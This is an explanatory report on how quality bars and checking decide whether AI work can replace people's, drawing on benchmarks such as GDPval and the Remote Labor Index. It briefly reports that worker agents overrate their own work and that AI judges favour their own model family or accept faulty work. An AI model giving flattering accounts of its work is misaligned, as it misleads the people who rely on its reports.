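# Where AI work is good enough: how checking and quality standards decide whether AI can stand in for people

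## What does it mean for AI work to be good enough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft letters, write software, take notes in medical consultations and answer customers' questions. How far such a system can replace a person depends partly on how often it makes mistakes, but also on how good the work has to be, whether anybody notices the mistakes, and who bears the consequences of those that go unnoticed. An AI that makes mistakes at the same rate in two jobs can be a sensible replacement in one and a dangerous one in the other, even though the jobs may look alike to the employer.

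Most of these systems are built around a large language model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. The model's rules come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when it gets examples wrong, and even the developers often cannot predict the particular failures that result. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. A person can read a chatbot's paragraph before using it, but an agent may send an email before anyone has read it.

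A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. Good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Testing methods are also still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST opened for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A benchmark score measures how often the work met one standard under one check, and an employer's standard and check are usually different.

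### The quality bar and the true error rate

The quality bar is the lowest standard of work that the person or process judging it will accept. A shopkeeper may accept any product description that names the right product, while a law firm sends back a contract over one ambiguous clause. The bar depends on who or what judges the work, so the same output can pass in one workplace and fail in another.

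Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much the choice of standard can matter. He tested four AI models, in three set-ups each, on six document tasks of the kind that financial firms do daily, which makes 72 combinations. The first standard was that of a sales demonstration, with everything right in a single run on a single case, and 57 combinations met it. The second represented daily use, and only 32 met it. It required at least 99% of elements correct over all cases and repeats, the same answer every time to the same input, quotations that occur in the source, and confidence ratings that help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most of the 25 combinations that met only the first standard failed the second on accuracy, but three were accurate enough and failed because they gave different answers on different runs, which a single demonstration cannot reveal. One practitioner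 set both standards, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that are cleaner than real ones, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the size of the drop.

The true error rate is the share of items with a fault that matters, whether or not anybody notices it, so it depends on which faults are judged to matter. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Other AI models then searched the notes for errors and judged which suspected errors were real. When told to throw out any suspected error that a defensible reading could excuse, the judging model found at least one fault in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. That share rose to 96.5% of the same notes when the same model was told to keep any suspected error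 that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

Fox and colleagues decline to call either figure the true rate. They showed two clinicians 13 suspected errors that the stricter review had rated important but still discarded, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. The sample is small, but it suggests that the lower figure is well below the rate of errors a doctor would want fixed. (The lead author has an address at a company, Composo, but none of the three scribes is the authors' own product.) An error rate, whether for people's work or AI's, therefore means almost nothing without the standard used to count the errors.

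### Four kinds of check

The detection rate is the share of faulty items in which someone notices the fault and can act on it. It depends mostly on the kind of check used.

An automatic test is a program that accepts or rejects work by rule. An online shop runs one when it refuses a card number with a mistyped digit. The last digit is calculated from the others, so one wrong digit makes the number invalid. Such a test takes very little effort to repeat, so an AI can keep trying until something passes. But the test misses any fault its rule doesn't cover. The shop's program, for example, will approve a valid number that belongs to somebody else's card. A verifier is any test, program, model or person that decides whether work is correct, and a false acceptance is a verifier's approval of faulty work.

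People only glance at much of the office work they receive. A manager skims the summary of a meeting, sees the right names and a sensible tone, and files it. An expert's inspection goes further, as when a surveyor examines a house before the buyer signs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, illustrates the difference with two imaginary analysts, each with an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Whether the twenty-eight minutes were worth saving depends on how much harm the wrong figures cause, and that harm often falls on someone other than the analyst. Errors also get harder to find as checking continues. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), early effort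 finds the obvious errors, and finding the rest takes recomputation, outside sources or a specialist.

The remaining check on work is its consequences. A badly laid roof leaks in the first heavy rain, even if nobody inspected it carefully. But consequences come late, and someone still has to connect them with the work that caused them, which is easy with a leak but much harder when a patient recovers a little more slowly than expected.

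Hospital studies show that the share of mistakes found varies greatly with the method of checking. In a comparison reported in the National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors*, three methods together found 617 cases of harm from drugs. Chart review found 65% of the cases, automated surveillance 45%, and voluntary reporting 4%. Only 12% turned up in both the chart review and the automated surveillance, so each caught many cases the other missed. Better checks can also cost more. Flynn and colleagues (2002) applied three methods to the same 2,556 doses and found that direct observation was more accurate than chart review but cost $4.82 a dose, compared with $0.63.

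An organisation cannot calculate its detection rate from its records alone, because they omit the faults nobody noticed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a procedure that gives reviewers fresh cases on which independent judges have already ruled. An organisation can also plant known errors, but this measures only how well reviewers catch errors of that kind. Either way, it has to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault.

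### What the employer sees

An employer choosing between a person and an AI rarely knows the true error rate of either. The employer sees the observed error rate, which is the true error rate multiplied by the detection rate.

Suppose a person errs on 4% of items and an AI on 12%, in work where somebody notices 90% of errors. The employer sees errors on 3.6% of the person's items (0.04 × 0.90) and 10.8% of the AI's (0.12 × 0.90). If somebody notices only 5% of errors, the employer sees them on 0.2% of the person's items and 0.6% of the AI's. The AI still errs three times as often, but both rates look excellent, and the difference is small enough that the employer could mistake it for chance.

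How many items the employer must examine to rule luck out is a standard problem in statistics. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, where p̄ is their average and n is the number of items needed from each worker:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the workers were equally good, the employer would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the employer would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

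| | 90% of errors noticed | 5% of errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, person (p₁) | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Observed rate, AI (p₂) | 0.108 | 0.006 |
| Average (p̄) | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| Top of the fraction | (0.7165 + 0.3048)² = 1.043 | (0.1750 + 0.0751)² = 0.06255 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.072² = 0.005184 | 0.004² = 0.000016 |
| Items needed from each (n) | about 200 | about 3,900 |

If each worker completes twenty items a day, the employer with the good check has an answer in two weeks. The employer with the poor check waits about nine months, by which time the AI has made about 470 errors and about 445 of them have gone out unnoticed. Stopping early doesn't help, because after 200 items there is still a 30% chance that the employer hasn't seen any of the AI's errors. When error rates are small, halving the detection rate roughly doubles the number of items needed.

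Real detection rates can be lower than 5%. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm a patient. Staff had noticed 22% of them, but only 1.3%, or about seven errors, were in the incident-reporting system, where a manager would look. The researchers also watched nurses give 7,451 doses and saw at least one error in 27.4% of them. None of those cases had an incident report. The detection rate therefore depends on whether it counts every error that staff notice or only those they report. A colleague on the ward may correct an error that never enters the figures the hospital uses to judge its staff.

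The worked example also generously assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are equally easy to notice. If the employer noticed 30% of the person's errors and 5% of the AI's, the observed error rates would be 1.2% for the person and 0.6% for the AI. The AI would appear to make half as many errors as the person while actually making three times as many. A similar reversal happened in Sydney, where the hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit.

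### Harmless faults and untraced faults

An employer may hear no complaints about an AI's work for a year for two different reasons. One is that its faults do little harm, as when a chatbot recommends a slightly dull film. Work is error-tolerant when a single fault does little harm even if nobody notices it, and a mediocre AI is good enough for such work. The other is that the faults do harm that nobody traces back to the work. Work is weakly checked when its detection rate is low, however much harm its faults do. Where those faults do serious harm, the AI only appears to be good enough.

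Institutions with strong reasons to notice serious harm can still miss much of it, so a year without reported harm is weak evidence that none occurred. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded cases of patient harm that its reviewers had already identified. About half were missing. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals were no more likely to have recorded severe events than temporary ones, and in 46% of the missed cases staff had not considered the event to be harm. Of the 48 recorded events on which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17. Another report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes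 failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital. None of these figures measures how often AI makes mistakes.

An employer therefore can't tell from a lack of complaints which kind of work the AI is doing. A direct way to find out is to have an expert inspect a random sample of work that has already passed, then follow up what harm the faults did and to whom. A few faults may be serious even when most are harmless. In the study by Flynn and colleagues, 35 of 457 medication errors (8%) were potentially significant for the patient, so someone who followed up only a handful could easily have concluded that medication errors are harmless.

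Work is quality-sensitive when a fault, or a result short of professional standard, causes substantial loss. Harm per error and detection rate can vary separately, and a familiar job fits each combination:

| | Most errors noticed | Few errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm per error (error-tolerant) | Serving coffee: a customer with the wrong drink asks for another | Tagging stock photographs: a wrong keyword hides one picture from a few searches |
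| Much harm per error (quality-sensitive) | Driving a bus: everyone on board knows about a collision | Prescribing drugs on a hospital ward: staff in Sydney missed 78% of the errors likely to harm a patient |

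## How far does AI's success rate fall as the quality bar rises?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from MIT FutureTech (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the same AI answers against several quality bars. They gave 60,845 ratings to answers that 41 language models had produced for 6,648 text-based job tasks. They judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits, but only 27% of them better than an average worker's.

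### Three bars for the same answers

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. They used GPT-5 to turn these into scenarios of about 150 words, each with all the information needed for an answer. They recruited US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker confirmed that a scenario was realistic and rated five models' answers to it, without knowing that AI had written the answers. The researchers discarded about 43% of the initial data and collected it again because of failed attention checks, implausible replies and similar problems.

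Answers were rated from 1 to 9 on how useful a hypothetical manager would find them. A rating of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing, and 7 to 9 meant the manager could use it without editing.

| Lowest rating that counts as success | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
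| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Raising the bar from minimally sufficient to average lowers AI's success rate by about 10 percentage points, and raising it again to superior lowers it by another 23. An employer who insists on at least average work would therefore reject about one usable answer in six, and one who wants AI to outdo the average worker would reject more than half.

### Why longer tasks make little difference

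Mertens and colleagues also asked how success changes with the time a person would need for the task. They fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted success rate between 0 and 100%:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

Here p is the success rate, T is the human working time in minutes, α sets the height of the curve and β its steepness. At the lowest bar α is 1.02 and β is −0.27. For a task of 100 minutes, log₁₀ T is 2, so the sum in the exponent is 1.02 − 0.54 = 0.48 and p is 62%. The same calculation with the published values for each bar gives:

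| | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 68% | 62% | 55% |
| Average or better | 58% | 51% | 45% |
| Superior | 33% | 28% | 24% |

Making a task a hundred times longer lowers AI's success rate at the minimal quality bar by 13 percentage points. Raising the bar from minimal to superior lowers the success rate by more than 30 points at any of these lengths.

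The small effect of length is surprising, because long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If a task fails whenever any one step fails, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps 60% of the time and a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. The flat curve suggests that most long tasks in the study don't work this way. A training plan with eight separate modules takes longer to write than a plan with one, but a mistake in one module doesn't necessarily spoil the other seven.

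METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a much steeper curve for software and research tasks, with a β of −1.08. Making a task ten times longer would cut the success rate from 60% to 34% on METR's curve, but only to 53% on the MIT curve. Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Workers' estimates of task time would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope that steep. Averaging over many models didn't explain the difference either, since the curves for single models were mostly just as flat. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, because METR's problems tend to have one right answer, unlike much office work.

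The check may also have become weaker as the tasks got longer. A worker can quickly see that a two-line reply to a customer is wrong, but may need hours to find the flaw in an answer to a week-long problem. If raters missed more faults in the longer tasks, the true curve would be steeper than the one in the data.

### What happens when the employer wants fewer failures

An employer can also be stricter by requiring a higher success rate. At the minimal bar, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. But throughout that period, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

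Such a large drop follows from the flatness of the curve. Solving the logistic equation for task length shows that raising the required success rate from p₁ to p₂ divides the feasible length by

10^[(ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁))) ÷ |β|]

For the best models, each tenfold increase in task length changes the log-odds of success by −0.308 (β). Raising the required success rate from 70% to 80% therefore cuts the feasible task length by a factor of about 56 ((1.386 − 0.847) ÷ 0.308 = 1.75, and 10^1.75 ≈ 56). For a model released in August 2025, that length falls from about two hours to about two minutes. Shortening tasks is a poor way to make these models dependable, because they fail fairly often even on very short tasks.

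### Differences between occupations

At the minimal bar, success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Engineering (55.1%), computing (55.6%) and management (56.0%) were near the bottom, while office support (63.9%) and healthcare practitioners (64.9%) were higher. The study covers only the parts of each job that a model can do in writing, so the figure for repair work excludes physical repairs.

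Part of the spread may reflect how strictly workers judged the answers rather than how well the models did. Workers rated answers in their own occupation, and a lawyer may demand more of a "minimally sufficient" answer than a mechanic does. The rates also don't measure the harm a bad answer could do, and a wrong dose usually matters more than a clumsy memo. The legal figure is based on 600 ratings, compared with more than 5,000 for healthcare practitioners.

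### How fast the failures are disappearing

Newer models were better by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave" in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks. They measured the speed of progress in two ways and extended the trend to 2030:

| | Time to halve the failure rate | Time to double the feasible task length | Projected success in 2030 |
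|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
| Average or better | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| Superior | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

At higher quality bars, the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster, but failures decline more slowly. When the authors describe progress as faster at these bars, they are right only about task length. Because the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, a tiny improvement in success greatly increases the feasible length, which is why the authors prefer to measure progress by success rates.

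The logistic model also explains why the failure rate takes longer to halve at the superior bar. The failure rate falls each year by a proportion of roughly δ × p, where δ is the yearly upward shift of the curve and p is the current success rate. With the published δ of 0.41 for the minimal bar and a success rate of 65%, failures fall by about 27% a year and halve in 2.6 years. The success rate is lower at the superior bar, so the same upward shift removes a smaller proportion of the failures.

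The projections assume that progress continues at its 2024 and 2025 pace. Mertens and colleagues regard them as an upper bound, because computing power for training may become too expensive and hardware and algorithms may improve more slowly. The projections also depend on the shape of the curve near 100%, where there is little data, although a different curve gave similar figures. Even if the projections are right, a 97% success rate means three failures in every hundred tasks, and Mertens and colleagues don't expect near-perfect work at the average bar until about 2035.

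### What the ratings leave out

Some features of the study make AI look better than it would in a workplace. Every scenario came with the necessary information, whereas an employee often has to find it in old emails or ask a colleague. The raters were not the managers who would have had to deal with the consequences, and nobody checked what would have happened if a firm had used the answers. The 40% failure rate at the minimal bar therefore counts only the failures that raters noticed. If they noticed only 80% of the answers that should have failed, the true failure rate would be 50%.

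Other features of the study make the AI look less capable. The researchers told the models to keep answers under 700 words, which may have hurt their performance on large tasks, though 84% of the answers were under 600 words. Each model had one attempt, with default settings. The pooled results also average over strong and weak models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so they understate what the best models could do even then.

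The raters also didn't score any work by people. An 8 means the rater judged the answer, from memory, to be as good as an average worker's, so we don't know how often an actual worker's answer would have reached 8.

### Comparing AI with an expert's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI directly with people. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied their own finished version of each, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal memo. Each task took a professional about seven hours on average.

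For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled versions by the AI and the professional, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a given task, so this check was more thorough than a manager's quick look. The blinding was imperfect because some models had a recognisable style and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally included its own name in its work.

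In these first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Its strength was layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's lead suggests that appearance influences even expert judges. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers gave it instructions, mostly about formatting, to check its files before submitting them.

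The judges also disagreed with each other. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time.

A loss to an experienced professional doesn't make work useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to grade a sample of GPT-5's losses by severity:

- They called about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.
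- They called about 26% bad and unfit for use, though not dangerous.
- In about 23% they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the AI's version.
- The remaining half or so were usable but weaker than the professional's.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, at most about 18% of all its work was unfit, and at most about 2% was catastrophic. It thus succeeds about two times in five when its work is judged against an expert's, and more than four times in five when the work only has to be fit for use. In quality-sensitive work, though, the catastrophic work could cost more money than the rest saves.

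The bar also determines whether trying the AI first saves any time. Suppose a professional reviews the AI's version and does the task from scratch whenever it falls short. With M for the AI's working time, R for the review, H for the professional's own working time and w for the share of AI versions accepted, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, checking its work took 109, and a professional working alone took 404. If 39% of the AI's attempts pass and the professional redoes the rest, the average is about 360 minutes per task. So although the model works 90 times as fast as the professional, using it makes the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. If the professional's bar is so high that fewer than about 28% of attempts pass (the model's time plus the checking time, divided by the professional's time), it would be faster to start without the AI.

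### Later scores, and who gave them

GDPval scores have risen quickly since then. The best score in February was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

That is a gain of 37 points in seven months, while Mertens and colleagues found gains of 8 to 10 points a year. The measures differ, and developers could prepare for the 220 GDPval tasks because OpenAI had published them. But such a large gain makes it doubtful that the MIT projections are an upper bound.

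The later scores don't all come from the same kind of judge. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard uses blind comparisons by human experts. When OpenAI reported the 84.9%, it didn't say who had graded the work. OpenAI had also built an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and less often when judging OpenAI's own stronger models. AI judges often favour answers from their own model family.

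The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a separate version called GDPval-AA, in which AI models judge the work. It scores models in Elo points, a chess rating system based on players' results against one another. The June 2026 version set human expert work at about 1,000 points and used three AI judges, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the current version instead fixes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at 1,600. Scores now compare models with one another and no longer show how often a model matches a professional.

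| | Leading score | Judges | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties | Human experts | A professional's work |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 74% wins or ties | Human experts | A professional's work |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 84.9% wins or ties | Not named beside the score | A professional's work |
| November 2026 (GDPval-AA v2.1) | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,866 points | A judge panel | Other models' work |

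The top two models in the November ranking are within the margin of error of each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* scores Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856, each with a margin of about 26 points. Newer models also don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, even though it was stronger overall. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have put less work into each task.

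OpenAI has moved away from publishing comparisons with professionals. In July, its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed GDPval-AA points instead, and the tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Like the MIT study, GDPval has the weakness that its tasks come with clear instructions and the relevant files. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the instructions help by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

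Brand and Burnham argue that even a near-perfect GDPval score would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. In the benchmark, a model gets one fixed request and produces one result, whereas an employee asks questions, receives feedback and keeps track of several projects. They expect models with high scores to change jobs instead, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

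They also reviewed APEX-Agents, a benchmark of investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in which the relevant files sit among many irrelevant ones. Its tasks take an expert about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the best score in February was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant files may explain only part of the gap, because an AI judge marks APEX-Agents answers against a list of required facts and the task writers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI. But the gap fits the MIT finding that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI will do it well enough. The Remote Labor Index, also in the review, is closer to ordinary commerce because it uses projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients.

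## How often would a paying client accept finished AI work?

On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent matched a paid freelancer on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026. Each project ends in a product that a client could buy, such as an animated advertisement, a set of floor plans or a 3D model of a ring. These products are harder for AI to make and harder to check than most of the written answers in the MIT study.

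### Real commissions, judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, game development, audio and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours, but some took more than 100, which raises the average to 28.9. The median price was $200 and the average $633. Most projects come from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. An agent receives the written brief and any input files, and must produce everything the client asked for.

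Mazeika and colleagues left out a good deal of remote work. They excluded jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and jobs whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded content writing and related fields because AI could already do many of those projects, so the scores probably understate how much of all freelance work AI can do.

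The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Three judges compare the two versions independently, and the majority decides. They ask whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has small flaws, they allow the AI the same flaws. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

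Judges took 11.4 minutes per judgment on average and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence that they judged correctly, because almost all the AI work failed, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers' own rechecks are better evidence. They audited every AI version that the judges had accepted, and they found no wrong rejections when they re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons. But a sample of 50 can't rule out wrong rejections in up to 5.8% of comparisons, so the true acceptance rate in October 2025 could have been as high as about 8%.

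No actual client took part. The judges could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which a client normally doesn't have, so they probably noticed more faults. The researchers also told the agents not to ask questions, and no client sent back a draft with comments, as clients often do with freelancers. The benchmark has no score for a second freelancer doing the same project. Freelancers probably chose samples they were proud of, so many competent people might not always match them.

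### From 6 projects to 99

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists the scores up to July 2026. The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model that the company announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240:

| | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
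|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Best score before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

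With 240 projects, chance alone could move the top score by about six percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, which is too little to be meaningful, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as either, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted its test after 218 projects.

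The automation rate gives a cheap project the same weight as an expensive one. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, which is half the percentage of projects it completed successfully. The rate also treats work that was almost acceptable as a complete failure. To detect progress among failures, Mazeika and colleagues had judges compare the agents' versions with one another. The judges generally rated newer models higher, even when neither version was acceptable.

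### Better tools, bigger budgets and a second agent

The models were not the only thing that changed. In the first round, agents either typed commands or operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard, and many had separate tools for generating images, speech and video. The desktop was little help at that stage. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects with the command line and 0.8% with the desktop, or four projects compared with two. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous set-up:

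| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default for agents using a desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Software | Command line or desktop | Both, with more than 30 professional programs |
| Checking before delivery | No separate reviewer | A critic agent |

The Center uses what it calls a worker-critic loop. One agent does the project, and a separate critic agent reviews the result as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The worker revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center added the loop because worker agents tend to overrate their own work. It found that the loop improved results and made extra spending more useful, but it gave no figures.

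It is therefore uncertain how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. The leaderboard doesn't include an older model retested with the July tools, which would be the simplest way to find out. The model clearly mattered, since Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 with the same tools. But the comparison is not quite equal, because Claude Fable 5 had three times the budget, as it cost more per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge).

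The larger budgets also reduce AI's price advantage. In the first round, an attempt cost $2.34 on average, far below any freelancer's fee. If every attempt by Claude Fable 5 had cost the full $150 limit, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average freelance price. The actual cost was lower because the Center chose a limit that most projects would not reach.

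The table of November scores doesn't list the tools or budgets used, and Anthropic refers readers to a separate technical document for its testing methods. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Claude Fable 5.1, so a fixed budget would buy 25% more tokens. The score more than doubled, so most of the gain probably comes from the model rather than the extra tokens.

A score of 41.3% still means that judges rejected almost three projects in five. Some employers may be stricter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

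### What was wrong with the rejected work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because one piece of work can have several faults:

| Fault | Share of AI work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings built from basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
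| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency between files | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance from one 3D view to the next |

Many of these faults, such as a video that stops after eight seconds, are so obvious that any client would notice them without special training. Mazeika and colleagues said this was why judging took so little time, and they expected it to take longer as the AI's work improved.

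The few successes were mostly in audio, images and text. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports and programmed interactive charts. Much of the failed work, such as in architecture and game development, required agents to look at or try out what they had made, and they often couldn't find and fix their own mistakes.

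By July 2026, some faults were harder to see. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of a rectangular emerald-cut one. The brief asked for an updated 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, and someone glancing at the picture might well approve it. Up close, though, the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. The Center considered the design unprofessional.

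The other project began with a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements of a home. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software calculates from a 3D model, so it shows how the designed room would look. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was a misshapen room without surface textures.

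A client who saw only the picture of the bathroom could easily think the design was finished, and might discover the problem only when a builder asked for the model. To find the fault earlier, the client would have to open another file in the right program. The ring's fault is easier to find, because anyone who knows what good prongs look like can see it by looking closely. The Center showed three examples of Claude Fable 5's work, including its versions of the ring and the bathroom, and concluded that a client would have rejected all three.

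### An AI judge that accepted too much

Paying people to judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This was an agent that opened both versions in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. Then it applied the same judge to two newer models:

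| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

If the human verdicts are right, at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge approved should have been rejected. The number is higher if the judge also rejected some of the 15 good projects. For an employer who relied on this judge, about two in three approved projects would not be good enough.

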